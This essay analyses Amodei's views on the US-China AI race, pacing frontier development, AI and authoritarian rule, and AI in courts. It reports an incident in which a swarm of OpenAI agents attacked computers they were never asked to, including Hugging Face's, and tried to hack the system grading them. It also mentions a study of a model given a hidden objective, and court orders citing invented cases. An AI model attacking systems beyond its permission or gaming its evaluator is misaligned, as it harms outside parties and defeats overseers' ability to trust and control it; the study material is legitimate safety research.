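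The table leaves out China's response. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) includes it in a model of two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The country that reaches AGI first receives a payoff *A*, and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents the danger of catastrophe. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, less than one half, of coming first.

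If China goes at the normal pace, the United States can raise its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x* by accelerating. Its expected payoff then rises by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), before subtracting *c*. If that gain is greater than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If *c* is greater, mutual restraint becomes stable, but mutual racing is stable too, because each country will still accelerate if it expects the other to. Each then needs a way to check that the other isn't accelerating.

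For example, let first place be worth 100, second place 20, and *x* be 0.3. Accelerating gains 0.2 × 80 = 16 points, so restraint can hold if the danger takes away more than 16 points. But Abraham and colleagues assume that second place is worth something, while Amodei thinks that coming second to an autocracy could be a disaster. If second place is worth −100, the gain from accelerating rises to 40 points, and restraint needs a much larger shared danger to hold. Countries therefore have more reason to race if they share Amodei's fear of autocracy, and more reason to hold back if they share Tegmark's fear of losing control.

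In a version of the model with many rounds, restraint is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and careful development is rewarding in the meantime. Tool AI would help by making careful development more rewarding. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that dangers that accumulate during the race could also create conditions for cooperation.

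### The turn towards pacing

In September 2026, eight months after calling a substantial slowdown untenable, Amodei wrote that AI companies must slow the rate at which their models gain capabilities. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

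Amodei still thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed limits on the pace of AI development, coordination between governments, and placing outside evaluators inside AI companies.

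Parekh (2026) reported in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed publicly the same day, while Washington and Beijing did not take up the idea. Leavy (2026) made the opposite objection to Tegmark's in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous but asked why the industry should police itself, especially when the company winning the race had made the proposal.

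The United States and China were at least talking. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to discuss pacing at their September meeting on AI. In July, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the American government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. By late November, Amodei had welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Although a hotline doesn't limit anyone's AI, it does suggest that rivalry and export controls have not ruled out all cooperation, as some critics of the entente feared they would.

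In November Amodei also explained Anthropic's own pause in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The pause was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, and was meant partly to better protect the model's weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy it. No safety incident had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

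Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that six weeks without pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. He expects Amodei's other measures to cause longer delays. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. If it did this throughout the period of fastest progress, Lifland predicts that the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei has suggested that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five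 months.

These estimates are very uncertain, but all are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would make a large difference.

Amodei has moved some way towards Tegmark. He now agrees that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to control it, and he wants governments to be able to block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. But his rules would let companies keep building unless the risk looked unacceptable, while Tegmark's would stop anyone from building AGI until its developer had shown that it was safe. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence while it tries to raise safety standards, and that even its own standards are "woefully inadequate". Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence on its rivals' standards but also speeds up the whole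 field.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China was determined to race regardless, even this critic of Amodei would resume research, going as slowly as he could while staying ahead.

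### How large the lead is in late 2026

In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but called such estimates uncertain. In November Amodei wrote that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, which is still short of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic wants by 2028. If the United States used all of a 6-to-12-month lead on safety, it would gain at most a year, and China would have caught up by then. To get two years without falling behind, the democracies would have to lengthen the lead or persuade China to slow down too.

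The figures for Huawei and Nvidia suggest that America's lead in chips is much larger than its lead in models. Chinese chipmakers have no access to the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and they cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Chinese AI executives complain that a shortage of computing power is holding them back. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

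China has so much less hardware that its models ought to be further behind than they are. Anthropic says they have stayed this close mainly through loopholes: smuggling, the remote use of chips abroad, and distillation, in which Chinese laboratories use thousands of fraudulent accounts to train their models on the outputs of American ones. If Anthropic is right, stricter enforcement would widen the American lead. But Anthropic also credits China's researchers with world-class talent, which export controls can't do much about. Nobody can say how much the lead would grow until the United States closes the loopholes.

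It had not closed the gap for remote use by May. At the end of November, Amodei was still asking for three bills, which Mowshowitz lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Amodei's case for pacing depends partly on such measures. He answers people who worry that a slowdown would help China by saying that the United States has other ways to hold China back, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

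Chinese laboratories often release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May Anthropic wrote that, despite the attention these models received, businesses used them less than the leading closed models. It also wrote that Chinese laboratories seemed to be starting to keep their best models to themselves.

Even so, a model a few months behind the best may be good enough for much commercial work. This matters more for Amodei's hope of winning other countries over with AI's benefits than for the military side of his plan, which depends on having the most capable AI. A government that can download a good Chinese model for free has less reason to accept the coalition's conditions.

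## Would AI weaken authoritarian rule or tighten it?

A secure lead in AI would protect democracies from dictators but wouldn't remove the dictators. Amodei relies mostly on the people living under them to do that, and he expects AI to help in two ways. It would improve health, education and mental well-being, which would increase support for democracy. AI that governments can't censor would also give people free information and expert advice on resisting.

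### Do richer and healthier countries become democratic?

Amodei thinks improvements in the quality of life have promoted democracy in the past "to at least some extent". He argues that people want to express themselves more once they have met their other needs, and that democracy is partly a form of self-expression. He adds that authoritarian rule thrives on fear and resentment.

The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset argued in 1959 that economic development favours democracy, and rich countries are more often democratic than poor ones. But this doesn't show that growth causes democracy, because something in a country's history could have led to both.

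Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Income and Democracy*, tried to separate the two by comparing each country with itself over time. In simplified form, they estimated this equation:

democracy of country *i* at time *t* = α × (its democracy one period earlier) + γ × (its income one period earlier) + δ*ᵢ* + μ*ₜ* + error

The term δ*ᵢ*, called a country fixed effect, is a constant for each country. It absorbs everything about the country that stays the same, such as its colonial past. The term μ*ₜ* absorbs whatever affects all countries at once, such as the end of the Cold War. With both terms included, γ measures whether a country becomes more democratic after its own income rises. *Income and Democracy* gives the example of the United States and Colombia. The United States is richer and more democratic, but the two countries also have very different histories. With fixed effects,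 the question is whether Colombia becomes more democratic as it grows richer.

Including fixed effects eliminated the association between income and democracy. A second method, designed to isolate the causal effect of income, also found no evidence of an effect. Over the past 500 years, however, countries whose incomes rose more also tended to become more democratic.

Other economists have challenged the null result. A working paper from the Kiel Institute, *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)*, argues that the method was bound to produce it, and that a small change in the estimation shows a strong effect of income. The worry is reasonable, because fixed effects discard all lasting differences between countries, and if income works slowly, those differences contain much of the evidence. Cervellati, Jung and colleagues (2012), in *Income, Democracy,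 and Critical Junctures*, repeated the analysis with fewer restrictions. They found significant effects that differed between former colonies and other countries and, among former colonies, varied with colonial history and early institutions. So we may learn little from the average effect about the poor countries where Amodei hopes for the fastest growth, since most of them are former colonies.

His claim covers health and education as well as income, so these studies don't settle it. But his own evidence has the weakness that Acemoglu and colleagues identified in the older research. Anxious or badly educated people may support authoritarian leaders more than others do because of something else, such as where they live, in which case treatment or schooling might not change their support.

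Timing is a bigger problem, because an effect that takes centuries may not show up in the 5 to 10 years that Amodei writes about. In his best case, growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa up to China's current income per person in that time, and China is a one-party state at that income. A government that hands out new cures may also become more popular. In a February 2026 interview with Amodei, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that trade with China had been right because it made more than a billion people much better off, and that isolating China might not have ended authoritarian rule. He gave North Korea as an example. Making people better off is a good reason to share AI's benefits with people in autocracies, whether or not it makes their countries democratic.

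### How unpopular governments survive

The second claim depends on the idea of common knowledge from game theory. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Amodei writes that repressive governments survive by denying people a kind of common knowledge, keeping them from realising that "the emperor has no clothes". In Hans Christian Andersen's story, the crowd can already see that the emperor is naked. When a child shouts it out, people learn that everybody else has seen it too.

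Suppose 80 of the 100 adults in a town oppose the government, and each of the 80 will protest only if they expect at least 30 others to come. Because people keep their opinions to themselves, each opponent guesses that only 20 others agree with them, so nobody protests.

Now suppose an AI privately tells each opponent the true figure. Anna learns that 80 people oppose the government, but she doesn't know whether the others have learned it. If she thinks they still believe the figure is 20, she will expect them to stay at home and will do the same. If the figure appears on a screen in the main square instead, everyone can see everyone else reading it. Each opponent then has reason to expect a large crowd, although they still have to agree on a day.

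People also differ in how many others must act before they will take a risk themselves. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this in 1978. Suppose ten people all want the government gone. The first will protest alone, the second needs to see one other person protesting, the third needs to see two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first person's protest brings out the second, then the third, until all ten are in the street. But if the police detain the second person the night before, the first protests alone and the other eight stay home, even though they still want the government gone.

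So free information can start a protest without converting anyone, and surveillance can stop one by finding very few people.

### An AI version of Srđa Popović

Amodei models the dissident's adviser on Srđa Popović, a leader of the Serbian student movement Otpor, which helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in 2000. Otpor activists once painted Milošević's face on a barrel, left it in a Belgrade shopping street with a stick, and invited passers-by to hit it. People queued for a turn, and the police eventually took the barrel away. The stunt was cheap and fairly safe, and everyone in the street could see how many others disliked the president.

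Amodei imagines a superhumanly effective AI version of Popović "in everyone's pocket" that dictators cannot block. He thinks extra intelligence would greatly improve skills like Popović's. In the examples above, such an adviser could suggest actions safe enough for people who would otherwise join only a large crowd, help them agree on a day, and show them how many others were likely to come.

But Popović had advantages in Serbia that a Chinese dissident lacks. Milošević faced opposition parties and some independent media, and he fell after trying to overturn an election he had lost. Otpor had worked hard to win over police officers, and much of the police force stood aside when crowds stormed the parliament in Belgrade.

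In January 2026 Amodei himself described how AI could remove that possibility. Today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and people often refuse to be as cruel as their rulers would like. Rulers who could use AI and armed drones instead would not have that limit. An AI adviser might be much better than Popović at persuading police officers to disobey, but it could still fail because AI and drones would have replaced most of them.

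### The Beijing experiment

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested a simple version of the free-information claim: that people will read what their government hides once they are able to. They followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing from late 2015 to April 2017. Of these, 331 already used tools for getting round China's internet censorship. The economists randomly divided the rest into four groups:

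| Group | Students |
|---|---|
| Free tool for 18 months, with encouragement to read foreign news | 650 |
| Free tool only | 313 |
| Encouragement only | 328 |
| Neither | 185 |

The tool was fast and normally cost $25 a month. The encouragement lasted four months, beginning with newsletters about foreign news sites and how differently they reported sensitive events. Four quizzes followed, each paying $2.50 for a correct answer that students could find within minutes on the front page of the *New York Times*' Chinese edition.

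Access to the tool alone changed very little. Nearly half the students never used it, and according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, fewer than 5% of those without encouragement used it for foreign news. Fear of being watched doesn't seem to explain this, since most users visited pornographic sites even though Chen and Yang had told the students that the server logged their browsing.

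Encouragement had a lasting effect. Students who received it along with the tool went from spending almost no time on the *Times*' Chinese site to 5.6 minutes a week. American subscribers spend about 12.9 minutes a week on the newspaper's website. The American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019) reports that around the fiftieth anniversary of the Cultural Revolution in 2016, after the quizzes had ended in March, these students spent about 9 minutes on the site, compared with about 2 for students who had only the tool. About 23% of the newly exposed students later paid to keep their access.

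The students' opinions changed too. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions reports that they trusted the Chinese government 21.3% less than students without exposure did, and were 64% more likely to plan on graduate school abroad. But Chen and Yang found no change in direct engagement with the regime, such as protesting.

Many of the students distrusted that government from the start, with 68.9% saying so in the first survey. The researchers also asked half the students only how many statements on a list they agreed with, so that nobody had to reveal a view on any single statement. This method gave almost the same figure, 69.7%. These were young people at elite universities, so the figure is weak evidence about China as a whole, and distrusting a government is very different from wanting to overthrow it. Still, ignorance of the government's faults was probably not the main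 reason these students didn't protest.

The experiment did not test common knowledge, because each student answered the survey privately and learned nothing about the others' answers. News did spread a little. When one student knew about a sensitive event, a roommate was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. Chen and Yang used these results to model the whole student population. In their model, sensitive news would reach everyone if all students got both the tool and the encouragement, but not if many more students got the tool alone.

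AI might do better than a news site at this. Few people will install a tool to read about underground water pollution, one of the quiz topics, but many would install one that helps with their work or explains a medical diagnosis. Something similar happened after China suddenly blocked Instagram in 2014, according to research by William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts that Chen and Yang cite. Many people got circumvention tools to keep using Instagram, and then looked at other blocked websites for the first time. But the Beijing students also had an attractive tool with many uses, and few of them used it to read the news until someone paid them to look.

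This complicates Amodei's view that democracies probably don't need to spread propaganda of their own, and that it is enough to counter autocracies' attacks and let information flow freely. In Beijing, removing the barrier was not enough, and the students needed somebody to recommend particular foreign newspapers. An honest recommendation is not propaganda, but many people will find it hard to tell the difference when the recommendation comes from a rival government that wants to change how a country is ruled, especially if an AI that is good at persuasion delivers it.

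### Can a government keep foreign AI out?

Amodei doesn't explain how democracies could stop autocracies from blocking or monitoring their AI, and China's experience with the internet suggests it would be difficult. At the time of the Beijing experiment, the Great Firewall, China's censorship system, blocked 12 of the world's 100 most visited websites and 9 of the top 20 news sites. Chen and Yang write that the government could also have thoroughly disrupted the tools people used to get around the firewall but mostly chose not to, presumably because businesses relied on them. The government did temporarily shut off some of the cheaper tools during sensitive periods, such as the annual meeting of China's legislature. Only about 3% of internet users regularly bought such tools.

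So ways around the firewall existed partly because the government tolerated them, which it could do with little risk while so few people used them to read the news. It would have a much stronger reason to close them if they gave everyone access to an AI that could advise them on bringing down a dictator.

In the interview with Patel, Amodei also suggested that AI might become so useful that authoritarian governments could not deny it to their people without losing power. Each person could then have an AI that defended them from surveillance. China left circumvention tools alone for a similar reason, but no Chinese company could offer a legal substitute for an uncensored connection to the world, whereas several offer good AI. A government can therefore let people use AI at work and still decide which AI they use. For now, companies such as Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland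 China.

Open-weight models are harder to block, because anyone who has downloaded one can run it without an internet connection. They can also come from authoritarian countries. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to answer questions the original avoided, including some about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, and released the result for anyone to download. Dissidents could share such a model on memory sticks. But it would be weaker than the best models and could not tell them what other people were planning that day, and the police could treat having it as a crime.

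Amodei told Patel that he didn't know whether AI would succeed where the internet had failed, but that it was worth trying ten things to see which worked.

### AI in the hands of the regime

Governments already use AI to control dissent, and there is evidence of its effect. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines facial recognition in China. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*, the researchers compared 9,267 instances of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly 3 million government procurement contracts. Local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their area, and areas that bought more had less unrest later.

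Beraja and colleagues also found that the companies with these contracts then innovated more, both for the government and for commercial customers. So repression helped pay for better AI, which could make further repression easier. This undermines the hope that dictatorships will fall behind because they stifle innovation, at least in this industry.

The study's data on unrest come from news reports, and officials who are good at surveillance may also be good at keeping protests out of the news, so some of the apparent decline could be a decline in reporting. But the result fits the example of the ten protesters, because a camera that identifies the first few people in the street may be enough to keep the rest at home.

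Chinese censors also seem to worry more about protest than about criticism. Chen and Yang cite work by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts showing that censors prioritise removing material about collective action. *A Randomized Experimental Study of Censorship in China* (2013) reports an experiment in which researchers created accounts on many social media sites around the country and posted randomly assigned texts, a more reliable method than watching which posts disappear. If censors mainly want to stop people from acting together, they may let an AI answer some awkward questions about the economy but still make sure it never helps anyone organise a march.

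Chatbots give authoritarian governments a new place to control information. China's rules for public generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require the services to uphold "core socialist values". When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, the models repeated four times as many of the Chinese government's inaccurate or misleading claims as American models did. The centre is part of the government of China's main rival, but anyone can download the models and check its findings. A slanted chatbot may be more effective than a blocked website, since a user who gets a fluent answer has little reason to look for another.

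Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that the Chinese authorities already use AI to censor speech. It said they had combined facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring in Xinjiang to carry out repression on a scale that people alone could not have achieved, and that China's exports of this technology had helped other autocrats stifle dissent. The company is an interested party here too, but journalists and researchers have extensively documented the surveillance in Xinjiang.

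Amodei expects powerful AI to make repression far worse. It could read all of a country's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. It could find small groups of disloyal citizens and break them up before they grew. A personal AI that had known someone for years might brainwash them into almost any belief. He thinks such repression may be the default outcome in China.

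His 2024 and 2026 essays therefore describe opposite futures for the same country, and either could be right, depending on who has the AI. But the government already controls the networks, the police and the companies that sell phones, and it may not need the best AI. As Patel put it, even AI much worse than everyone else's might be enough to keep North Korea's government in power.

### Liberation or interference?

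Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, gives the plan its most sympathetic reading. He thinks it could democratise China peacefully, in two stages. First, the democracies would offer Beijing AI-enhanced goods and services if it stopped its aggression towards Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. Then AI would defeat China's censorship, and better-informed citizens would build a movement strong enough to achieve democratic reforms. The Chinese people would make the final decision.

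The trouble is that Beijing can read about the second stage before agreeing to the first. Corr suggests that governments might voluntarily lift censorship in return for AI's enormous benefits. But he assumes that democracies have a monopoly on the most powerful AI, and their current lead is much too short to give them one.

Many governments would call the plan interference, and some critics who dislike those governments might agree. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that Amodei sees China as an existential threat rather than as a country of people with the same basic desires as everyone else. It calls for people to work together through international institutions. The objection is a little unfair to this part of his argument, which depends on Chinese people wanting the same freedoms as others.

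Amodei had suggested that powerful AI could make autocracy unacceptable. Patel objected that the leading country would then seem to decide which governments may exist. Amodei replied that he had been exploring that view, not necessarily endorsing it. He said that committing to overthrow every authoritarian government would cause those governments to take dangerous steps now, and might be impossible to carry out. He hoped instead that dictatorships would become "morally obsolete". Yet in the same conversation he hoped that AI could be built to have a "dissolving effect on authoritarian structures", and a government that expected to be dissolved would probably take the same dangerous steps.

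In January 2026 Amodei went well beyond opening a channel, calling it a high priority to help democracies use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". That is covert action, and it makes the rest of his plan look more suspicious. If Chinese officials claimed that a free AI service was a foreign intelligence operation, they could cite his essay as evidence.

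The best defence of the free-information part is that people are entitled to information. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to receive it "regardless of frontiers", and a government that blocks a newspaper interferes with its readers' exercise of that right. This defence works well for an AI that answers questions truthfully, including questions that embarrass democracies, but it is weaker for an AI Popović, which would help people remove a government.

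Using an AI adviser could also put dissidents at risk. In 1956 some Radio Free Europe broadcasts encouraged Hungarians to believe that the West would help their uprising. No help came, and Soviet troops crushed the uprising. A company running an AI adviser would have far more information about its users than a radio station had about its listeners, including who had asked how to organise a strike. Chen and Yang promised their students that they would erase the survey data if officials pressed them to hand it over. A company advising millions of dissidents would have to make a similar promise and protect the data from a hostile state's hackers.

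## Could AI make courts more impartial?

Amodei also wants AI to improve countries that are already democratic, and he begins with their courts. He writes that countries under the rule of law promise everyone equal treatment and basic rights, but that people do not always receive them.

### Vague laws and biased readers

Amodei thinks legal systems have struggled for centuries to be impartial because real life is too messy for exact formulas. Lawmakers and courts therefore rely on vague standards, which biased people have to interpret. His two examples, both American, are the ban on "cruel and unusual punishment" and an old obscenity test that asked whether a work was "utterly without redeeming social importance".

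A precise rule leaves judges less room for bias, but it can penalize people who had good reason to break it. A ban on driving above 50 km/h needs almost no interpretation, but it applies even to a father taking his bleeding daughter to hospital. A ban on driving "unreasonably fast" would spare him, but a judge could also use it to excuse a friend who had no good reason to speed.

Ordinary software can apply a clear rule, such as a speed limit, but not a vaguer one. Amodei mentions smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, for example by releasing a payment when a parcel arrives. They haven't transformed the law, because ordinary code can't settle many of the disputes people have. He thinks AI might be able to, since it is the first technology that can make "broad, fuzzy judgements in a repeatable and mechanical way".

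Amodei writes that AI could at the least help judges make decisions, and he does not propose replacing them. He also wants such systems to be transparent. Researchers would study how developers trained a model and then use interpretability to look inside it for hidden biases, which nobody can do with a human judge. He accepts that people are right to worry about AI discriminating, but he thinks a mature system could be fairer to everyone.

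### Repeatable, impartial and just

Amodei moves quickly from "repeatable" to "impartial", but they are different. A system is repeatable if it always gives the same answer to the same case. It is impartial if its answer doesn't depend on facts that shouldn't matter, such as the defendant's race. A model that added six months to every rural defendant's sentence would be repeatable but not impartial. A model that gave every shoplifter ten years in prison would be repeatable and impartial but still unjust.

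Suppose courts decide 1,000 cases, and 200 of the defendants are immigrants. Human judges get 100 cases wrong, with the same error rate for immigrants as for other defendants. A model gets only 50 wrong, but all 50 involve immigrant defendants.

| | Errors among 200 immigrants | Errors among 800 others | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 20 (10%) | 80 (10%) | 100 |
| Model | 50 (25%) | 0 | 50 |

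The model halves the number of errors, but an immigrant's risk of a wrong decision rises from 10% to 25%. That risk depends on how many of the defendants are immigrants. If 600 were, their risk under the model would be 50 in 600, or about 8%. The model would still be biased against them, but they would be slightly safer with it than with human judges.

Appeals may also correct fewer errors. Someone who is unlucky with one human judge may do better with the next, but someone who appeals to a court using the same model will probably get the same wrong answer. On the other hand, human judges' scattered errors are very hard to find because they form no pattern, while a model's similar errors show up in the statistics, and the developer may be able to correct them all at once. For that to happen, someone has to look for the pattern and have the power to insist on a correction.

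### How models decide test cases

The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges a simulated appeal based on a real war crimes case from the former Yugoslavia. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. The judges responded mostly to how sympathetic the defendant seemed and largely ignored the precedent, whereas a judge who followed the law strictly would have done the reverse.

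Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had behaved the same way. They then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, for instance by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or telling it to consider sympathy. The model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

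This looks like the impartiality Amodei hopes for, but the researchers concluded that if experienced judges are better at the job than students, a model that resembles students is missing something. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and they edited, Posner and Saran (2025) added that they doubted strict rules should exclude human emotion in many cases. But their experiment could not show that the judges were wiser. A defendant's likeability has little to do with whether the lower court applied the law correctly, so the judges may have been showing favouritism.

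In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described a follow-up in which human judges and AI models had to work out which state's or country's law governed a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models made no mistakes. This is good evidence that AI can apply technical law reliably, but Amodei's argument is about standards that require moral judgement.

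Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested that kind of judgement more directly. They ran six experiments, covering about 50,000 decisions, on short cases in which following the rule conflicted with doing justice. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges. People tended to balance the two aims, whereas models told either to follow the law or to do justice largely ignored the other. Asking the models to give reasons made little difference, but asking them to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid.

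The models also varied far less than people did, so they were repeatable, as Amodei expects. But they did not weigh competing considerations, which is most of what vague standards are for. Whoever wrote the instruction had in effect decided whether the models would put the rule or justice first.

Following the rule strictly does not guarantee equal treatment either. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, started with 1,100 Chinese court documents and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or wealth, or whether the court broadcast the trial. This produced 177,100 versions of the facts, covering 65 characteristics that should not affect the sentence. For each characteristic they estimated, in simplified form:

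log(sentence in months + 1) = constant + α × (changed detail) + (a constant for each case) + error

The constant for each case is a fixed effect, as in the research on income and democracy, so α measures the effect of the changed detail alone. If α is 0.1, the sentence is about 10% longer. The researchers ran this test on 96 details for each model. About five would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance, so the researchers counted a model as biased only if clearly more than five did.

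By this standard, 14 of 15 models were biased. Changing a single detail altered the sentence in more than 15% of documents on average. When a defendant's sex or registration as a rural resident affected the sentence, the models were generally more lenient to women and tended to give rural residents longer sentences. Earlier studies had found the same biases in human judges.

Models whose sentences came closer to those human judges had imposed were also more biased, probably because a model that imitates judges better also copies more of their prejudices. This is a serious problem for Amodei's argument, because developers train AI on what people have written, including biased judges.

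The study is limited because most of the models were small or medium-sized, and on average they missed the real sentence by more than five years, so no sensible court would have used them. But newer and larger models in the sample were no less biased than the others.

Other tests show mixed progress. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) changed the order in which models read the evidence for and against a defendant. The order affected GPT-4o's verdicts more than those of the later GPT-5.2, and better instructions did not reliably remove the effect. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that prestige influenced models less than it influences people, but that models showed a stronger "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of people's character because someone has wronged them.

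The strongest evidence for Amodei's view comes from a simpler kind of AI. Winter's *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* describes a study of bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained a program on records from 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, then tested it on more than 100,000 other cases. It was much better than judges at predicting who would miss court or be arrested again. In simulations, it could reduce missed court dates and rearrests by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. When the researchers made it release every racial group at the same rate, it still reduced missed court dates and rearrests by 23%.

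Judges seem to have done worse partly because they gave too much weight to the current charge and too little to the defendant's record. But these are estimates, since nobody knows what the people in jail would have done if judges had released them. And while researchers can check whether a defendant on bail comes to court, no later event shows whether a punishment was cruel.

### Can anyone see a hidden bias?

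Amodei wants to address the risk of biased models by looking inside them. Interpretability can already do some of this. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested models on hiring decisions and found that including realistic details about the employer led to differences of up to 12% in interview rates between races or sexes. The bias favoured Black and female applicants and did not show in the models' written reasoning. In open-weight models, the researchers found the internal patterns that represented race and sex and neutralised them, which reduced the gap to less than 1% in most cases.

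But they knew which biases to look for. It is harder to find biases nobody has thought of, which a court would also want to do. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. A court that rents a model over the internet would have the same limited access as the fourth team.

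Amodei wrote in April 2025 that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. As of December 2026, no one can yet certify to a judge that a model has no hidden biases.

Even where the science of making AI transparent works, a company can keep its system secret. According to Winter, more than 20 American jurisdictions use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes. Its formula is a trade secret, so defendants can't challenge the reasoning behind its predictions.

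Courts could learn a great deal about a model without interpretability by giving it the same case a thousand times with one detail changed, as Hu and colleagues did. Nobody can test a human judge this way, because the judge would remember the last version. Amodei doesn't mention this method, but it is probably the best support for his claim that people can examine AI more thoroughly than they can examine judges.

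Models can also produce explanations, but Posner warned in his lecture that the reasons an AI gives may not be what led to its decision. Winter points out that human judges, too, may give respectable reasons for decisions they reached on other grounds. He also argues that citizens need to know what alternatives were available. With a program like Kleinberg's, voters could see how many more people a city would have to jail to reduce crime by a given amount, and politicians would find it harder to hide that choice.

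### What courts and arbitrators do now

Many judges already use AI. A December 2025 survey of American federal judges received 112 replies from a sample of 502 (Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, 2026). About 62% of respondents used at least one AI tool in their work, though only 5.4% did so daily (Practice Source's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work*). A third allowed or encouraged AI in their chambers, while 20% banned it (Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*). Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

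In 2025 two federal judges admitted that their staff had used AI to help draft orders that contained errors, according to PYMNTS. One was Henry Wingate, who had blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in schools and colleges. In October 2026 an appeals court lifted his injunction and gave the case to another judge, after his orders had cited invented parties and quotations and a case that did not exist (Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*). Lawyers make such mistakes too. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) describes a judge who removed the lawyers on both sides of a case.

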